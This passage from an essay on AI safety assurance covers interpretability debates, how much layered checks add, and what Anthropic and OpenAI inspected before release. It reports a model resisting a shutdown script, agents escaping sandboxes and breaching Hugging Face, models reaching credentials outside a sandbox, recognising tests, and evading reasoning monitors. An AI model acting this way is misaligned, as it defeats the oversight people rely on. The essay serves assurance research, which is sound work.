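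Nanda's view is a forecast about research, and he isn't very confident in it. He says he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. Researchers could also use near-complete understanding without proving that the rest of a model is harmless, by running only the part they understand. If that part could do useful work on its own, a deception circuit in the remaining 0.1% wouldn't matter. Current methods are far from this, even for the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed.

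### The dispute over what to aim for

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The best argument for giving it priority is that a deceptive model can give whatever answers its examiners want to hear, but the computation behind those answers is probably harder to fake. Nanda replies that people who argue this way hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability, which has deep problems too. Amodei's goal also falls short of a guarantee, since a method that met it could still miss some problems.

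In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind described its turn to "pragmatic" interpretability. The team now picks problems that matter for safety, measures progress on tasks with checkable results, and tries simple methods first. The interview with Wiblin includes a supporting case in which a model had interfered with a script that was going to shut it down. To find out whether this was a sign of something sinister, the team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested it was just trying to finish its task. When they changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the resistance fell to zero, and they ended the project without using any advanced tools.

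Checkable tasks mostly reward finding things that researchers can confirm in some other way, so a team could become very good at these tasks without getting any closer to showing that something is absent.

Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, defends the ambitious aim of fully understanding networks. He argues that understanding a mechanism helps most when behaviour fits several explanations, as when a model might be scheming. He compares this to switching from printing a few values at a time to using a debugger, which shows a program's whole state. Gao also expects real understanding to carry over better to future models. Nanda replies that the obstacles seem too great to overcome before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level systems. Both could be right, because a research programme can be worth funding even if it will probably finish too late.

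In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) doubts that the ambitious aim would help even if it succeeded. He mainly criticises "enumerative safety", the plan of listing all of a model's features and checking them for danger. Like Elhage and colleagues, he notes that a feature for something dangerous, such as guns, may only mean that the model can recognise it. He worries instead about abilities of the whole system, such as situational awareness, which would include knowing the date, the location and what the user needs. A model without that knowledge would be much less useful.

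Checking which circuits use a feature, as Elhage and colleagues suggest, would deal with the gun example. But Segerie also notes that harmless parts can combine into something harmful, so checking circuits one at a time could also miss harm. His practical objection is harder to answer. He predicted that if a company discovered deception in a GPT model, it would probably have done so with ordinary prompting. AuditBench mostly supports this prediction, since the best tools there worked entirely through text.

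Segerie also quotes Hubinger's point that a deceptive model need not have a plan until it sees an opportunity, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for the jungle. This is a serious problem for an inspection before release, when there may be no plan to find yet. It matters less for a monitor that reads activations while the model works, because the monitor would be running when the opportunity came.

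These disagreements mostly concern where to put research effort over several years. None of the five has shown how to certify a frontier model today, so a developer with a model ready for release needs several checks, whoever is right.

### How much a second check adds

Two checks that each miss 10% of dangerous models together miss

miss rate of the first × share of those misses that the second also misses.

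If the checks are independent, the chance that both miss a model is 10% × 10%, or 1%. If they miss the same models, it is 10% × 100%, or 10%, and the second check adds nothing.

Real checks are probably somewhere between these. Suppose that 5% of dangerous models evade every check, and that each check's other misses are independent.

| Number of checks, each missing 10% | All misses independent | 5% evade every check | Same misses every time |
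|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% | 10% |

Three independent checks would reach Nanda's 99.9%. In the middle column, no number of checks can catch more than 95%. With the earlier 10% prior, the risk after two clean results is 0.11% if the checks are independent, 0.58% in the middle case, and 1.1% if they miss the same models.

The arithmetic also assumes that both checks examine every case. Nanda suggests using low-compute probes as a first layer and running a more intensive check only on the cases they flag. This saves a lot of computing, but the second check can't catch what the probes miss. If each check catches 90% of the harmful cases it examines, together they catch 90% × 90%, or 81%, which is worse than either alone. Such a system mainly reduces false alarms. To keep the miss rate low, developers have to set the first layer's threshold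 low and use the second layer to rule out the many harmless cases that get flagged. Sending the second layer a random sample of unflagged cases also helps.

### Measuring the overlap

Researchers can measure overlap by running both checks on the same planted models and counting how many both miss. Suppose each check misses 20 of 200 planted models. If the misses were independent, both checks would miss about two of the same models, or 1%. If both miss eight, the joint miss rate is 4%, four times the rate expected from independent checks.

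The estimate depends on only 20 cases. The second check caught 12 of the first one's 20 misses, or 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. If the first check's miss rate is 10%, the rate at which both checks miss could be about 2% to 6%. A benchmark with only 14 behaviours, like AuditBench, would leave one or two misses to compare, too few to estimate how much the two checks' misses overlap.

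For problems that nobody planted, two teams could search separately and compare lists. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations. If one team finds 30 problems, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists, the estimated total is

30 × 24 / 18 = 40.

The two teams have found 36 problems between them, so about four remain. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent. If there are problems that neither team can detect, the estimate leaves them out, so the total is too low and the system looks safer than it is.

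Checks can share blind spots even when they look different. A model that can detect when it is being tested could pass many behavioural tests for that reason alone. Automated graders from the same model family as the system they judge may make the same assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### What Anthropic inspected and concluded

Anthropic has included inspections of model internals in several system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. For Claude Mythos Preview, its researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, the features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and the researchers estimated which ones affected the output. In the card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic describes monitoring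 activations for signs of a preset list of concepts, including deception and awareness of being tested. Searches like these cover only one layer or a list chosen in advance, so they can't support a claim that something is absent from the model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, concludes overall that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. It does not claim that the model contains no dangerous mechanism. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls Anthropic's automated behavioural audit of thousands of simulated scenarios the company's most comprehensive alignment test, and says that its alignment testing still has limits.

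An outside review may not cover what an incomplete inspection missed. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before release, but it studied the model's effect on AI research and did not try to assess its alignment. A reader who knows only that outside experts tested the model could easily assume that they checked its alignment too.

The judgement of "low" risk refers back to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. There Anthropic claims that unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely if it is pervasive, meaning that it would affect the model's behaviour generally. Four weaker claims support this:

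- Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with deliberately adversarial training suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- It is somewhat unlikely that the training of these particular models produced it.
- It is unlikely given the results of the alignment assessment.

Several weak arguments can together justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, that would weaken the alignment assessment, and perhaps the evidence from earlier models too. For severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, Anthropic claims that the expected harm is low, which is more cautious than saying such misalignment is unlikely to exist.

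In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low" after disclosing incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. These incidents, which occurred outside the alignment assessment, showed that its earlier confidence was too high.

The newest release scored well in a sandbox test, but the result is hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from everything else. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model, Fable 5.2, also said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model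 did. Mythos 5.2 may be better behaved, better at recognising tests, or both. Anthropic says this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. It again rates the risk as low, and lists interpretability as evidence alongside monitoring, transcript reviews and external tests.

### What OpenAI inspected and concluded

OpenAI uses internal inspection mainly to watch models as they run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that read activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI expects the responsible teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. The system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

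OpenAI later replayed the records of the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In September, the monitors also caught a model within 15 minutes of its reaching the internet during training. These results are useful, but catching two out of two is compatible with a miss rate of up to 78%. The replay is also weaker evidence than the live case, because OpenAI built the expanded monitoring system after learning of the attack.

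OpenAI is also trying to write safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) sets out practices for reinforcement learning. The company calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express (*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). It recommends monitors with a high true positive rate, and limits on how often a model may recognise tests before work has to stop. It doesn't claim that its models are free of misalignment.

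By November, OpenAI had gone further and made safety cases part of its process. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during the research phase, so it trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before each new stage. This is a sensible way to use an incomplete inspection, because an alarm can stop a run but a clean result isn't enough on its own to remove the other protections.

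Some of those protections may be getting weaker together. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's November system card, quotes findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz notes that monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

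Outside reviewers now have more to work with. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give four organisations access to some internal resources, including unreleased models and training data. One is Goodfire, whose interpretability researchers will analyse models during training. Another, Apollo Research, will test four claims, which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists:

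- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about internal use is an absence claim, but it covers a record of past events rather than everything a model might do. Apollo could in principle search the whole record, but it would still need to know how often its search misses an attempt. It plans to report the questions it couldn't assess, which would make its conclusions much easier to judge.

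### Wording the conclusion

Reviewers can avoid a lot of false confidence by matching their wording to their evidence.

| Wording | Evidence required | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "Found" | One case, confirmed by changing it and observing the effect | How many other cases there are |
| "Not found by a search of this measured power" | The scope of the search and its miss rate on comparable planted cases | Cases unlike the planted ones |
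| "Bounded under these assumptions" | A proof or estimate, with every assumption stated | Other inputs and properties, and any assumption that is false |

A report of a search that found nothing might read, with invented figures: "We searched this model for hidden loyalties and found none. The same search found 57 of 60 independent planted cases, so with 95% confidence it misses at most about 12% of cases like them. It wrongly flagged 2 of 40 harmless models. This is the third version of the model we have searched." The last sentence matters because earlier failures change how much evidence a pass provides.

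Anthropic writes in the Opus 5.5 card that it has "not found evidence" of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way of getting around the model's safeguards). That wording is honest, but how reassuring it is depends on how often the same testers find a jailbreak when there is one.

An inspection report should state each bound together with its assumptions. The compact proofs hold as long as the mathematics and the program are correct, but the heuristic estimate for three rare conditions also depends on the conditions being independent.

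A conclusion should also cover only the inputs that researchers tested. To check whether Claude Opus 4.6 was hiding coded messages in its written reasoning, Anthropic trained it on paraphrased reasoning, which should destroy such a code, and its performance did not suffer. Mowshowitz objects in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the test used competition mathematics problems, where a model would have nothing to hide. The result supports the claim that researchers found no sign that a code helped on these problems, but not the broader claim that the model does not use coded messages.
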